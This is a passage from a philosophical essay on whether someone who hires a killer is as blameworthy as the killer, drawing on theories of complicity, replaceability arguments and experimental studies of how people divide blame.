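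Kutz treats Tally's case as complicity without causation, because the brothers would probably have succeeded anyway. Kaiserman replies that if the warning would have given the victim a chance, the brothers' plans were not enough by themselves to ensure his death, and Tally's interference helped to ensure it. Kaiserman's argument is more convincing, because the court blamed Tally for taking something away from the victim, which is an effect even if nobody can show that it was decisive. The spare burglary tools are harder for a causal theory to explain. Perhaps they gave the burglar confidence, but if he forgot that he had them, it is difficult to say what they contributed.

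Joint participation also doesn't cover everyone the law calls an accomplice. In Bazargan-Forward's case *Guardian Devil*, a woman with a grudge against a bank notices robbers inside and a patrol car approaching. She distracts the police by pretending to need help, and the robbery succeeds. The robbers don't know she exists, so they are hardly acting with her. The law can still treat her as an accessory, and the obvious explanation is that she contributed causally to the robbery.

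### Having authority over the killing

Bazargan-Forward thinks causation is enough to explain why Carol is to blame in the ordinary case. He turns to authority because of cases like *Assassination Fund*, in which a villain asks other criminals for donations so that she can hire a hit man to kill a politician. Hundreds of small sums arrive, far more than she needs, and she hires the hit man, who kills the politician. No single donation makes a difference to whether the politician dies, and any one donor's money might go unspent, but every donor seems to be to blame for the murder.

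Bazargan-Forward's solution is that each criminal, by donating, accepts the villain's promise to hire a hit man, and the villain then acts on the donors' behalf. This gives the donors a very limited kind of authority over her. Carol does not outrank Dan, but once he has promised her the killing, only she can hold him to the promise or release him from it. The relationship is stronger if both people see themselves as being in it, if more is at stake and if the agreement is firmer. Dan's promise to Carol would be informal, which weakens the relationship, but the stakes are high because a life depends on it.

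On this view the promise matters even if it does not influence what the other person does. In *Yard Cleaning*, a man asks a woman to clean his front yard, and she agrees. Later she passes an ugly yard and cleans it because she can't stand the sight of it, not realising that it is his. In the process she recklessly damages the neighbours' orchids. Bazargan-Forward holds that the man is liable for the damage, although his request had no influence on her. Even if that is right, people can owe compensation without being to blame, so the case gives only weak support for blaming Carol for a killing that she did not influence.

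In his later book, *Authority, Cooperation, and Accountability* (2022), Bazargan-Forward describes a division of labour between a *deliberator*, who settles what the act is for, and an *executor*, who carries it out. In its chapter *Establishing a Division of Agential Labor*, he argues that promises and agreements can set up this division, and so can requests, although requests are not binding. All three do this by giving the executor a "protected reason", a reason to do the act together with a reason to disregard most of the considerations against it.

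*Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability* (Blomberg, 2024) discusses an example from Bazargan-Forward's book in which an athlete hires a thug to maim her rival before an Olympic competition. According to Bazargan-Forward, the purpose of the maiming is to help the athlete win, even if the thug doesn't know why she wants it done. In the same way, Dan's shooting would have the purpose of getting Carol her inheritance. Carol's authority makes her accountable for the fact that the killing has this purpose, but her accountability for the fact that Dan kills depends instead on her causal influence over him.

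Part of this seems right. If Victor's widow learned only that Dan had wanted 20,000 pounds, she would not feel she knew why her husband was dead. She would, in Bazargan-Forward's phrase, "look through" Dan to Carol. The division of labour may also affect Dan. *Divided agency, manipulation, and regret* (2024) describes the theory as holding that the reasons of the person who outsources an act are relevant to whether someone else may carry it out, and to how doing so reflects on the character of whoever carries it out. Dan might then be worse for killing on behalf of a greedy sister than if his client had a better reason.

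Blomberg objects to Bazargan-Forward's claim that none of this requires a causal link. Suppose that after hiring the thug, the athlete learns of a credible threat to kill her rival if the rival competes. She now wants her rival out of the competition to save the rival's life. Bazargan-Forward holds that the purpose of the maiming changes with the athlete's reasons, even if she can no longer reach the thug. Blomberg compares this to a man who throws a stone at his neighbour's window out of spite and, while the stone is in the air, notices a fire in the kitchen. The man can't turn the throw into a warning by wishing it were one. Blomberg also asks why, if no causal link is needed, the athlete could not change the purpose after the maiming but before her trial. He concludes that the theory describes an important way people become accountable for what others do, but that it works only because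 the deliberator's reasons help cause the act.

Appealing to authority doesn't fully solve the *Assassination Fund* case either. Blomberg says it makes each donor accountable for the purpose of hiring the hit man, but we would also like to hold the donors accountable for the hiring itself. He says he is less sure what to think about this case.

Kaiserman's test offers another way of dealing with the donors, although he does not apply it to them. Suppose the hit man costs 20,000 pounds and 300 people each give 100. Any 200 donations would have been exactly enough, and each donation belongs to some such group, so each would count as a cause. Kaiserman uses the same reasoning to explain why each vote in a unanimous election is a cause of the result. But the test would also count the money that stayed at the bottom of the barrel, and it is not obvious that unspent money helped to cause anything.

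### The three variants

In *Already Resolved*, whether Carol contributed causally to the killing depends on how her money affected Dan. Gardner doesn't require the money to have been decisive. He thinks someone who eggs on a kidnapper is complicit if the words encourage him, even if he would have gone ahead without them. For Gardner, it is no defence that the same wrong would have happened anyway, unless the person acted to avoid that other wrong. Kaiserman asks whether there was any chance, before Carol paid Dan, that he would back out. A second fee probably makes a hit man less likely to back out, so in a realistic version of the case she would have contributed something. If Dan was already fully resolved and the money changed nothing, she only tried to contribute.

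Kutz's theory supports blaming her even then, because she paid as her part in the killing. So does Bazargan-Forward's, because Dan promised her the killing and delivered it. In Bazargan-Forward's own version, *Double Promise*, an assassin has already agreed to kill a politician for a generous client. She accepts a second, paltry offer from a man called Mastermind and promptly forgets it. Bazargan-Forward thinks the politician's family should look to Mastermind's reasons as well as the first client's. Blomberg sees no reason why they should. Mastermind is accountable for trying to have the politician killed, but he failed to bring the killing about. Blomberg seems right, since nothing about Mastermind helps explain why the politician died.

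In *Lost Order*, Carol has done everything she could to have Victor killed, and Victor is dead. But Dan knows nothing of her wishes and has promised her nothing, so she has no authority over him, and any shared plan exists only in her mind. Kutz might still allow some blame for her as an accomplice, because her message could have made a difference and he is willing to justify liability for attempted complicity. The causal theorists disagree with each other. According to Gardner, Moore counts people whose encouragement nobody hears as non-causal accomplices. Gardner replies that they have only tried and failed to be accomplices, which describes Carol better. She may be as wicked as if the courier had been honest, but she is no more connected to this killing than a stranger who happened to wish for it.

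In *Provocation*, by contrast, Carol has no agreement with Dan and no part in any plan of his, but she intentionally brings about the killing. Gardner's theory easily ties her to it. Kadish would say that she influenced Dan, who might not have acted without her. Kaiserman would say that whether she caused the death or only contributed to it depends on whether Dan could reasonably have acted otherwise after what she told him. He applies the same test to Iago, whose lies led Othello to kill Desdemona. Dan clearly could have acted otherwise, so Carol only contributed.

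Bazargan-Forward considers a similar case, *Drug Theft*, in which a drug dealer persuades a man to steal another dealer's supply by telling him the advantages of doing so. He allows that the persuader may be accountable for the theft as an intended result of the advice, but denies that the theft has the persuader's purpose, because advice does not give the listener a protected reason. In *Provocation*, this would mean that Victor died for Dan's revenge and not for Carol's inheritance. Blomberg doubts that giving something a purpose requires authority. If I ring you at half past five to wake you for a train, your phone buzzes for the purpose of waking you, because that is why I made it buzz.

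The table gives the verdict that each kind of tie supports when taken by itself.

| | Causing | Taking part | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol hires Dan | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the killing's purpose |
| *Already Resolved* | Only if her money had some effect on Dan | Yes | Yes, for the killing's purpose |
| *Lost Order* | No, only an attempt (Moore disagrees) | Doubtful, since there is no shared plan | No, since Dan promised her nothing |
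| *Provocation* | Yes | No | No |

The causal account gives the most convincing verdicts. If Carol is to blame for Victor's death in *Provocation*, as Blomberg's argument implies, then an instigator can be to blame for a death without a shared plan or a promise. And if she is guilty only of an attempt when her money has no effect on Dan, then a plan and a promise are not enough to make her to blame for the death.

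Some philosophers doubt that there has to be a single tie. *A Deliberative Conception of Moral Complicity* (Donohue 2021) describes a student who tells her roommate that she is going to cheat in an exam. The roommate nods along, although she hopes it won't happen and nothing she could say would prevent it. Donohue holds that the roommate is complicit because she failed to talk it through honestly, but allows that there may be other sufficient grounds for complicity, including causal contribution and intentional participation. Someone who believes in several grounds can accept *Provocation* and still think that taking part in a plan is sometimes enough.

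On all of these views, Carol is tied to the killing when she hires Dan, but they differ on whether hiring him is worse than provoking him. Suppose she wants the inheritance just as much in both cases and is just as likely to succeed. If only her intention and causal contribution matter, she is equally to blame for the death in both cases. If Bazargan-Forward is right, she has something more to answer for when she hires Dan, because he then kills Victor for her purpose and not for his own revenge.

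## Other things being equal, is it worse to order a killing or to carry it out?

Carol and Dan are both to blame for Victor's death, but which of them is more to blame? We assume they are alike in other respects, so that the only difference is between ordering a killing and carrying it out. Both know exactly what they are doing, could have refused, and intend Victor to die. Both also act for money, since a difference in motive would raise a separate question.

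An argument that one role is worse has to rest on something that comes with the role. A hit man may have killed before, but that doesn't come with the role, since this could be Dan's first killing. The argument also has to bear on blame for this killing, since a fact about Dan might show that he is dangerous without showing that he is more to blame for Victor's death.

### Reasons for thinking Carol worse

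The killing was Carol's idea, and the philosopher Frances Kamm gives a lot of weight to who takes the initiative. McMahan (2010) argues against her in *Responsibility, Permissibility, and Vicarious Agency*. Both start from a case that Bernard Williams invented for *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), his book with J. J. C. Smart. A captain in a South American army is about to execute twenty innocent villagers. He offers to free nineteen of them if Jim, a visitor, will shoot one himself. If Jim refuses, all twenty will die.

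Kamm holds that if Jim accepts the captain's offer, the captain bears all the blame for the death, because he proposed it. But suppose the captain made no offer, and Jim learned from a brain scanner that the captain would free nineteen villagers if somebody else shot one. If Jim then shot a villager unasked, Kamm thinks Jim would bear some of the blame.

McMahan doubts that who takes the initiative can make this difference. In one of his variants, the captain makes the offer only because he overhears Jim muttering about whether to shoot someone. In another, the captain makes no offer but says, within Jim's hearing, that he would release the others if someone would shoot one. It is hard to say who takes the initiative in these cases, and McMahan suspects that any rule precise enough to decide them would look arbitrary. He also finds it hard to believe that the captain could determine who is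 to blame by choosing whether to make the offer or wait for Jim to suggest it.

Carol's case has the same problem. Suppose Dan hears her complaining about Victor in a pub and offers to kill him for 20,000 pounds. She goes home, thinks it over and pays. The killing is now Dan's idea, but Carol hardly seems less to blame than if she had approached him. Taking the initiative may be evidence of how much she wants Victor dead, but it is weak evidence, because people can eagerly accept somebody else's suggestion.

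Kamm's argument also requires that blame can move from the person who acts to the person he acts for. In her example, a lawyer evicts a poor tenant for a landlord, and she thinks only the landlord is to blame. McMahan replies that the landlord has no moral permission to evict the tenant, and so can't pass one on to the lawyer. If the lawyer isn't to blame, that is because his professional role excuses him, though he still acts wrongly. Dan has no such role, and Carol can't give him permission to kill Victor because she has none herself.

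One argument for thinking Carol worse is that she would have found another killer if Dan had refused, so Victor would have lived without her but not without Dan. This depends on who else happened to be available, because it assumes that nobody else would have paid for Victor's death. If Victor has several rich enemies and Dan is the only hit man for miles around, Victor would have lived without Dan but not without Carol, even though Carol and Dan do the same things in both cases. Carol's persistence is relevant to how we judge her, but if we blame her because she would have asked other men, we should also blame Dan if he would have looked for other clients.

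Carol has probably thought about the killing for longer, too. She may have brooded on it for a year, while Dan agreed to it over a drink, so she had more chances to see that it was wrong and drop it. But deciding so quickly to kill a stranger is not obviously better, and Carol might have taken a year because she found the decision hard. Dan also has to think about the killing when he plans it.

A more serious charge is that Carol corrupted Dan, which Blomberg thought might make an instigator more blameworthy. If Dan had never hurt anyone before Carol offered him 20,000 pounds, he now has to live as a murderer partly because of her. His mother might complain of this, though Dan could hardly do so, since he took the money.

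But corrupting Dan is a different wrong from killing Victor. It adds to what Carol has to answer for without making her more to blame for Victor's death. It adds less if Dan has already killed five people, because she can't corrupt him much further, although she is still encouraging him to carry on. A killer can also corrupt his client. In the pub version, Carol might never have gone beyond wishing her brother dead if Dan had not made it so easy to have him killed.

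Finally, hiring Dan keeps Carol away from the danger and the sight of the killing. Victor might shoot back, and the police might catch Dan at the scene, while Carol is at a dinner party with an alibi. This looks cowardly, but Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of an essay he published in English in 1975, warns against confusing judgments of acts with judgments of people. We can admire the qualities someone shows in acting and still think he acted wrongly. Dan may be braver than Carol, but his courage doesn't make the murder any less wrong.

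Someone further from the killing can also have more power. The Jerusalem court that convicted Adolf Eichmann thought that responsibility generally increased with distance from the person holding the weapon. But it was judging the organisers of mass murder, who commanded many killers, whereas Carol commands nobody.

### Reasons for thinking Dan worse

By the time Dan aims at Victor, Carol may have done everything she is going to do, but Victor will live if Dan lowers the gun. Bernard Williams draws a distinction that helps explain why this seems important. Another person's act can be part of the outcome of what I do, but my own act can't be. When Carol pays Dan, she can only predict whether he will shoot, while Dan doesn't have to predict it because he decides.

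This is a real difference between them, but it is less clear that it makes Dan worse. Carol also had a decision that was entirely hers, which was whether to pay him. And the killer doesn't always have the last chance to stop. Suppose Dan fixes a bomb with a timer under Victor's car, gives Carol the code that will disarm it, and boards a plane. For six hours only Carol can save Victor, and she does nothing. Dan seems no less of a murderer for having left. In the ordinary case, too, Carol may be able to call Dan off by phone until shortly before he fires.

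The last chance may matter because the death is more certain by then, and Bazargan-Forward allows that the odds can affect how wrongful an act is. But the odds depend on the people involved. Blomberg points out that someone with poor aim might be more likely to bring about a death by talking to the right person than by firing a gun. If Dan is a nervous beginner who will probably miss, and Carol is ready to hire three more men if he does, her decision may make Victor's death more likely than Dan's shot does.

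Dan also has to face Victor, and Bazargan-Forward thinks this can reveal vices in him. But Carol might have the same vices and never need to show them, and a hit man with a long-range rifle needn't face anyone either. Blomberg accepts that causing another person to do something may take different skills, efforts, virtues and vices from doing it oneself. He thinks these differences can affect our view of the person, but not how the person comes to be blameworthy for the wrong itself.

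Cruelty that shows in the killing is different. As with Omar and Stringer, any cruelty that Carol had no reason to expect counts only against Dan. Blomberg also considers the reverse case, in which Carol wants Victor to suffer but Dan kills him painlessly in his sleep. Her wish for him to suffer does not then add to her blame for the killing. Neither case gives a reason to think that hit men are generally worse, because instigators can order cruelty and killers can avoid it.

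The killer's and the client's ties to the victim don't show which role is worse, because in another case the client might be the stranger and the killer the brother. Dan's part may also seem worse because he is willing to shoot a man he has nothing against for 20,000 pounds. But Carol is doing it for money too, and she is betraying a brother who may have trusted her, while Dan owed Victor only what anybody owes a stranger.

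If Dan will kill anyone for a price, he is a danger to anybody with a rich enemy, while Carol is mainly a danger to Victor. That is a good reason to fear Dan more, and perhaps to keep him in prison for longer, but a poor reason to blame him more for Victor's death, since the people he might kill next year are not part of what he did to Victor. If offering his services to all comers is itself wrong, he deserves blame for that as well, just as Carol does for corrupting a beginner. A man who takes only one such job, because he is short of cash, is no less the killer of the person he shoots.

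### "If I refuse, someone else will do it"

Dan might say in his own defence that Carol would have hired somebody else. Philosophers call this replaceability. Glover's examples include the hired killer and the supervisor of a gas chamber, since someone else can always be found to do the work. Most people don't take the excuse very seriously, but Glover, who is defending a consequentialist approach himself, thinks it is hard to refute, especially for those who judge acts by their outcomes, as consequentialists do. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a teaching summary of his essay, explains that on this view an act that would really make no difference isn't wrong.

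The excuse that the victim "would have died anyway" is often false, though. Suppose Dan has a 90 per cent chance of killing Victor if he accepts the job. If he refuses, there is an 80 per cent chance that Carol finds a replacement, who would also have a 90 per cent chance of success. Victor's risk of death is then 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. By accepting, Dan raises that risk by a substantial 18 percentage points. A refusal may also give the police time to find Carol.

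Taking or refusing a job also has side effects. Glover's main example is a scientist considering work on chemical weapons. By refusing, the scientist can look for more useful work, help in a small way to make weapons research less respectable, and campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts while disapproving of the work, the habit of deceit may spread to the rest of his life. Glover calls side effects that reinforce themselves *spirals*. For example, when people lose confidence in a currency, they stop buying it, which reduces confidence further. Something similar might happen to contract killing if more hit men refused. Clients would find it harder to hire anyone, fewer would try, and fewer men would enter the trade.

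Glover concedes that side effects won't always be enough. He imagines an obscure scientist with a large family, no influence on his colleagues and almost no hope of another job. We could similarly imagine that Dan has a hungry family and that a rival will certainly shoot Victor tomorrow if Dan doesn't.

Glover, following David Lyons, thinks it won't help Dan's critics to ask what would happen if everyone did the same, because a full description of the act includes the fact that somebody else would otherwise do it. If everyone in that position took the job, the outcome would be no worse than if they all refused and others replaced them.

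Glover has another principle for people who each do a tiny part of a large harm. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are sitting down to lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. Instead of stealing one bowl each, every bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. The principle doesn't help with Victor's death, because it works only for harms that come in degrees. For all-or-nothing results, Glover accepts that a person's act may change nothing.

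So if only outcomes matter, a hit man will in rare cases do nothing wrong by accepting the job. Jim's case suggests that this view leaves out the difference between what people bring about and what they fail to prevent. Bernard Williams argues that consequentialism makes people equally responsible for both. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty villagers, and their relatives could truthfully tell Jim that he could have prevented it. But Jim's refusal would not *make* Pedro shoot, because Pedro has intentions of his own. The captain would also be lying if he said that Jim had left him no alternative.

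Suppose Dan turns Carol down and she hires Ned, who kills Victor. Dan has left Ned an opportunity, but he hasn't killed anyone. Victor dies whether or not Dan takes the job, but Dan also needs to know that if he takes it, he will be the one who kills Victor.

Jim has a far better case for shooting than Dan. The villager he shoots would have died anyway, nineteen others survive, and the villagers are begging him to accept. As MacAskill (2013) points out in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, even Bernard Williams thought the utilitarian was "probably right" about Jim. Williams objected to how easily utilitarians reach that answer. Dan saves nobody, and if he shoots Victor instead of leaving it to Ned, the main difference is that Dan gets the 20,000 pounds.

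Glover is suspicious of people who refuse to take part in an evil that will happen regardless. He calls their rule the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. He thinks following it can be a selfish concern for clean hands. If Jim refused in order to preserve his integrity, nineteen more people would die. But if Ned really will kill Victor in the same way, only Dan loses anything by refusing. So one can agree with Glover about Jim and still find no fault in a hit man who refuses.

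Gardner gives the best explanation of why replaceability does not remove blame. He considers an arms dealer who argues that if he didn't sell the weapons, a competitor would, so his sale and the competitor's lost sale cancel out. Gardner replies that the dealer has committed one wrong and prevented another, and that these don't cancel out because he has to answer for his own dealing in a way that he doesn't have to answer for his competitor's. The competitor's sale could justify the dealer's only if the dealer sold the weapons in order to prevent it.

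Dan could meet that condition if Ned was going to torture Victor to death and Dan shot Victor to spare him. In the actual story, Dan did it for the fee. The excuse would also cover too many people. If Dan and Ned are both available, each can say that the other would have done it, so neither would be to blame for shooting Victor. Carol could use the same excuse if a business rival was about to order the killing.

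MacAskill accepts that being replaceable can justify taking some harmful jobs, but not a hit man's. An engineer might join a petrochemical company so that she can give most of her salary to charity. If her replacement would have caused at least as much pollution, her taking the job makes nobody worse off, and the people she helps are better off. MacAskill calls some other careers "reprehensible", including that of hit man. He doubts that a morally sensitive person could bring himself to do such work, worries that it would give philanthropy a bad name, and thinks there are strong moral reasons against it that don't depend on the consequences.

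MacAskill sets a moral limit on what the replaceability argument can justify, although a post on the Uehiro Centre blog objects that there is none. But it is not clear that his reasoning puts the limit in the right place. He defends a harmful career if nobody ends up worse off or if the harm is only a side effect. A hit man intends the death, so he fails the second test. He might pass the first, though, if he was sure that Ned would otherwise do the job and he gave his fee to a hospital, because Victor would be no worse off and the patients would be better off. Such a man fails Gardner's test, because he didn't shoot Victor in order to stop Ned.

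Replaceability might still lower Dan's blame a little. Suppose he would never kill a man who had any chance of surviving, and accepts only because he is certain that Victor is doomed. He then shows less disregard for Victor's life than a hit man who doesn't care either way. But replaceability helps him only if it affected his decision. If Dan never thought about Ned, or would have taken the money anyway, he has shown the same disregard as a hit man with no competitors. Gardner likewise holds that people can't defend what they did with facts that played no part in their reasoning. Surveys could show whether the public makes any allowance for replaceability, but that wouldn't settle whether Dan deserves it.

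### Equally to blame, or no ranking at all?

On the *parity view*, Carol and Dan are each fully to blame for the killing, and neither role is worse in itself. Blomberg's measure of full blame supports this view. Carol and Dan both intended and foresaw the death, and neither has an excuse, so by that measure they deserve the same blame for it.

Carol and Dan may still not be equally to blame overall. Carol may also be to blame for corrupting Dan and betraying her brother, and Dan for hiring himself out or for cruelty that nobody ordered. These further wrongs can make either of them more blameworthy than the other.

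Someone who thinks that killing with one's own hands is worse in itself will object that Blomberg's measure leaves this out. Gardner, for example, insists that killing and contributing to a killing are morally different. But the difference he describes is in what each person answers for. Dan answers for killing Victor, and Carol for procuring the killing. That difference alone doesn't show that one is worse than the other, and neither do the arguments that the killer has the last chance to stop and that he faces the victim.

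A more sceptical position is that the two roles have no general ranking. A mild form of this view is hard to deny. Blomberg bases each person's blame on that person's own will, so a ruthless instigator may be worse than a reluctant killer, and a ruthless killer worse than a reluctant instigator. This fits well with parity, which holds only that the roles are equal when everything else is equal, and in real cases everything else never quite is.

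A bolder version is that Carol and Dan may not be equally to blame, even though neither is more to blame than the other. Suppose we can't say whether it is worse to have a brother killed or to kill a stranger for money. If the two were exactly equal, the slightest change should make one worse. Now suppose Carol hesitates for one more night before paying, which makes her very slightly less to blame. Dan should then be worse, but few people would feel able to say so. Perhaps, then, the two were never exactly equal, and their blame can't be measured on a single scale.

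A defender of parity can reply that we are just bad at measuring. If you hold a heavy stone in each hand and can't tell which weighs more, adding a gram to one won't help you tell, but the stones still have definite weights. The bolder view is more tempting when we compare everything Carol and Dan have done wrong than when we compare only their parts in the killing. Betraying a brother and being for hire are very different faults, but Carol and Dan both intended the same death.

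### Does Carol gain anything by hiring instead of shooting?

The other comparison is between Carol as she is and Carol if she had shot Victor herself. Much more is equal here, since the brother, the inheritance and the wish to have him dead are the same and only the method changes. In one of Blomberg's two cases Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, and in the other he gets Omar to do it. The cases suggest that Carol is no less to blame for ordering the killing than she would be for carrying it out, at least if both methods are equally likely to succeed.

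Carol might say that she could never have pulled the trigger, and this could be to her credit. Glover says that if Jim refused to shoot because he couldn't bring himself to do it, he would be showing a splendid trait that had too strong a hold on him. The same trait has too weak a hold on Carol, because her horror of shooting her brother only makes her change the method. She would deserve credit for it if it had made her give up the plan.

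She might also say that hiring Dan gave Victor a better chance of surviving. As with replaceability, this helps her case only if it influenced her choice. If she had picked an unreliable man because part of her hoped he would fail, we might think slightly better of her. More likely, she picked Dan because she thought he would be better at killing Victor than she would.

Philosophers disagree more generally about whether people should care more about avoiding their own wrongs than about preventing other people's. *Agent-relativists* think they should, while *agent-neutralists* think people should care about both equally. Gardner sympathises with the agent-neutralists. On their view, other things being equal, it should make no difference to Carol whether she kills the victim herself or gets Dan to do it.

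An agent-relativist might be kinder to Carol because the shooting is now Dan's wrong, but would still tell her to take special care to avoid hiring him. As Gardner points out, my own actions include my contributions to yours, so hiring Dan is one of Carol's own wrongs.

McMahan suspects some bad faith in people who persuade themselves that the blame for what they do will fall on somebody else. He mentions that some volunteers in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments overcame their reluctance to hurt a stranger when the experimenter told them that he would be responsible. Carol would be doing much the same if she told herself that it was really Dan who killed her brother.

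Hiring a killer is also worse than shooting in one respect, because it draws other people into the murder. Carol could shoot Victor without involving Dan, Ben or Sal, but hiring Dan involves all three. If they were all in the business already, this may not add much to her blame. But if Dan had never killed before, Carol is probably more to blame, all told, for hiring him than she would have been for shooting her brother herself.

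## How do ordinary people divide the blame?

In experiments by Cheung and colleagues, participants usually blamed the killer somewhat more than the instigator. This is close to the result we should expect if neither role is worse in itself, which is that people who know only that one man instigated a killing and another carried it out blame them about equally. The size of the difference depended on what the instigator wanted, and in an experiment about companies, participants put more of the blame on the decision-maker.

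### An attack on instructions

Cheung and colleagues ran four experiments, with 90, 256, 136 and 384 British adults. For the first, they wrote a short story about a trial, loosely based on *R v Rook*, a 1993 English case. One man contacts another online, meets him and gives him instructions for attacking a woman. Three days later the second man attacks her in her home, and she dies of her injuries. At the trial, the attacker says he would not have done it without the instructions. The instigator says the attack was the main cause of her death.

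Participants rated how much each man caused the death, how blameworthy he was and how much punishment he deserved. Each scale ran from 0 to 100, with 100 on the punishment scale meaning life imprisonment. Everybody answered twice, once freely and once with the two men's ratings required to add up to 100. The researchers then converted the free ratings into shares and averaged the two sets.

| | Killer | Instigator |
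|---|---|---|
| Cause | 58.4 | 41.6 |
| Blame | 54.2 | 45.8 |
| Punishment | 54.4 | 45.6 |

All three differences are statistically significant, meaning they are too large to attribute to chance. The gap in blame is about half the gap in causation, so participants seem to have thought the killer did more to cause the death without blaming him in proportion. The average of 54 to 46 doesn't show how many participants blamed one man more than the other. Everybody might have blamed the killer slightly more, or most might have blamed the men equally while a minority blamed the killer much more.

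Cheung and colleagues called the killer a "hired gun" in their 2024 report of the experiment, but the story they gave participants mentions only instructions, not payment. It also describes an attack without saying that either man wanted the woman dead, so some participants may have supposed that the instigator wanted her hurt and that the other man went too far. The story therefore differs from the case of Carol, who asked for a death and paid for it.

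The second experiment added two stories and, for half of the participants, another event between the attack and the final harm. In the longer version of the killing story, the woman survives the attack with a damaged leg and later dies when the injury makes her fall downstairs. Participants who read the longer versions rated both men as less of a cause and as deserving less punishment, but did not blame them significantly less. They still judged the man who carried out the attack more harshly than the instigator.

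In an earlier experiment with 99 people, Cheung and colleagues found no significant difference between the two men when the victim died on the stairs. They got the same result when they used that story again, but not with the two new ones, in which the person who does the harm is a friend or acquaintance of the instigator. They suggest that people may be more lenient towards a hired gun because he has an outside incentive such as money, while someone who harms a person for a friend without any clear incentive seems to have a worse character. This could be true, but participants would have had to imagine the money, and the experiment was too small to compare individual stories reliably.

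### When the instigator wants the victim dead

In the third experiment, Cheung and colleagues made the intentions explicit. The instigator told the other man either to kill the woman or only to "rough her up." The other man either meant to kill her or killed her by accident while roughing her up. She died in all four versions. The table gives the average ratings from the 2024 report, combining the versions in which the killer did and did not mean to kill.

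| | Killer's blame | Instigator's blame | Killer's punishment | Instigator's punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instigator ordered a beating | 94.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| Instigator ordered a killing | 92.3 | 91.9 | 89.5 | 90.3 |

When the instigator ordered only a beating, participants blamed him clearly less than the killer. When he ordered a killing, their ratings of the two men did not differ significantly on any measure, and the gap in blame was less than half a point. With a sample of 136 people, a small difference could have gone undetected. Afterwards, 37 participants could not correctly say who had intended to kill, but excluding them did not change the pattern.

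Participants also explained their ratings in their own words. When both men meant to kill, 24 people mentioned the instigator's intention and only two mentioned the killer's. Comments about the killer mostly described what he physically did. Participants seem to have judged the instigator largely by what he wanted. They may have rarely mentioned the killer's intention because they could infer most of what they needed to know about him from his actions.

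The fourth experiment was larger and combined the different intentions with all three stories and the further event. Overall, participants again blamed the killer more. The gap in blame was smaller when the instigator intended the worst outcome and larger when the killer did. In a contract killing both normally intend the death, so the instigator's intention narrows the gap while the killer's widens it.

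Cheung and colleagues' results give little support to the claim in their abstract that the instigator's intention to kill also reduced blame for the killer. In the third experiment, the killer's blame fell by less than two points, while the instigator's rose by almost seven. In the fourth, the gap between the two men's blame ratings narrowed, but neither rating changed significantly.

A real drop in the killer's blame would suggest that people treat blame as a fixed amount. But in the third experiment, participants blamed the killer heavily in every version, and they blamed the instigator just as heavily once they knew he wanted the woman dead. For a case like Carol's, these ratings are better evidence than the 54 to 46 split from the first experiment.

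### More necessary but less to blame

In the fourth experiment, participants also estimated how likely the harm would have been without each man. They put the chance at 14.8 per cent without the instigator and 22.6 per cent without the killer. So they thought the instigator was more necessary to the harm, but they rated the killer as more of a cause and more to blame.

This is a problem for the simple theory that people judge how much someone caused by asking what would have happened without him. That theory predicts that people would judge the instigator to have caused more. Cheung and colleagues consider several other explanations. One is that people give weight to physical force and direct contact with the victim. Another is that the killer has more control over the details, since changing how he attacks would alter the victim's injuries more than changing the instructions would. Participants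 may also have thought that the killer had the last chance to prevent the harm or could better foresee it.

Acting closer in time to the death doesn't seem to be enough to make people blame the killer more. In the second experiment, participants still blamed the killer more when a later event finally killed the victim. But the killer acts after the instigator in every version, so the experiments can't rule out timing. Cheung and colleagues propose testing a story in which the instigator tells someone to poison a drink and the victim dies at once. The poisoner would then act close to the time of death without using force.

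Participants in the same experiment thought it 68.6 per cent likely that the instigator would have asked somebody else if the killer had refused or been unavailable. Yet they estimated only a 22.6 per cent chance that the harm would have happened without the killer. They may have assumed that most other people would refuse, or they may have taken the question about his absence to mean what would happen if nobody attacked the victim.

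People who thought it more likely that the instigator would have asked someone else did not blame the killer significantly less. They blamed the instigator more, by about 2.7 points for every ten-point increase in how likely they thought this was. Dan could therefore expect little sympathy for arguing that Carol would have hired another man, and the argument might make people angrier with Carol. But the killer's blame ratings were already close to the top of the scale, so it is hard to detect what affects them.

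Participants' estimates of whether the killer would have caused a death without the instigator, however, did not significantly predict how much they blamed him. It is hard to defend blaming Carol more because she was ready to ask other men without also blaming Dan more because he was ready to work for other clients.

### When the decision-maker gets more of the blame

Gantman and colleagues found the opposite ranking in *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents*. They gave 144 Americans a story, modelled on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, in which an oil rig explodes, kills 15 workers and pollutes the sea. One company made all the decisions about installing the rig, another installed it and a third owned it. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated blame at 78.8 for the company that made the decisions, 60.8 for the installer and 46.5 for the owner. They ranked the companies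 in the same order for punishment.

The deciding company in the story was also leasing the rig, and it failed to activate a safety device that should have prevented the spill. Participants may have blamed it partly for this failure, which was separate from its instructions to the installer, so the story doesn't cleanly compare blame for making a decision with blame for carrying it out.

Two further experiments avoid that problem. They adapt a story by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, in which the chairman of a company approves a profitable programme that will also harm the environment. In Gantman and colleagues' versions, the vice-president plans the programme and carries it out. Each man's score is the average of participants' ratings of his blame and of how far he intended to affect the environment. In the first version, with 56 participants, the chairman scored 78.0 and the vice-president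 76.8. The vice-president had brought the programme to the chairman, so participants might have thought it was the vice-president's idea. In the second version, with 164 participants, the programme was clearly the chairman's idea, and the scores were 73.2 and 63.9. The decision-maker's lead is much smaller in both versions than in the oil spill, and it may depend on who had the idea.

Gantman and colleagues also changed the story so that the programme helped the environment. Participants held the chairman far more responsible for the harm than they credited him for the help, but the difference was much smaller for the vice-president. The researchers conclude that people see someone who carries out a decision as less of a moral agent. That would be surprising for a hit man, whom Cheung and colleagues' participants judged very severely.

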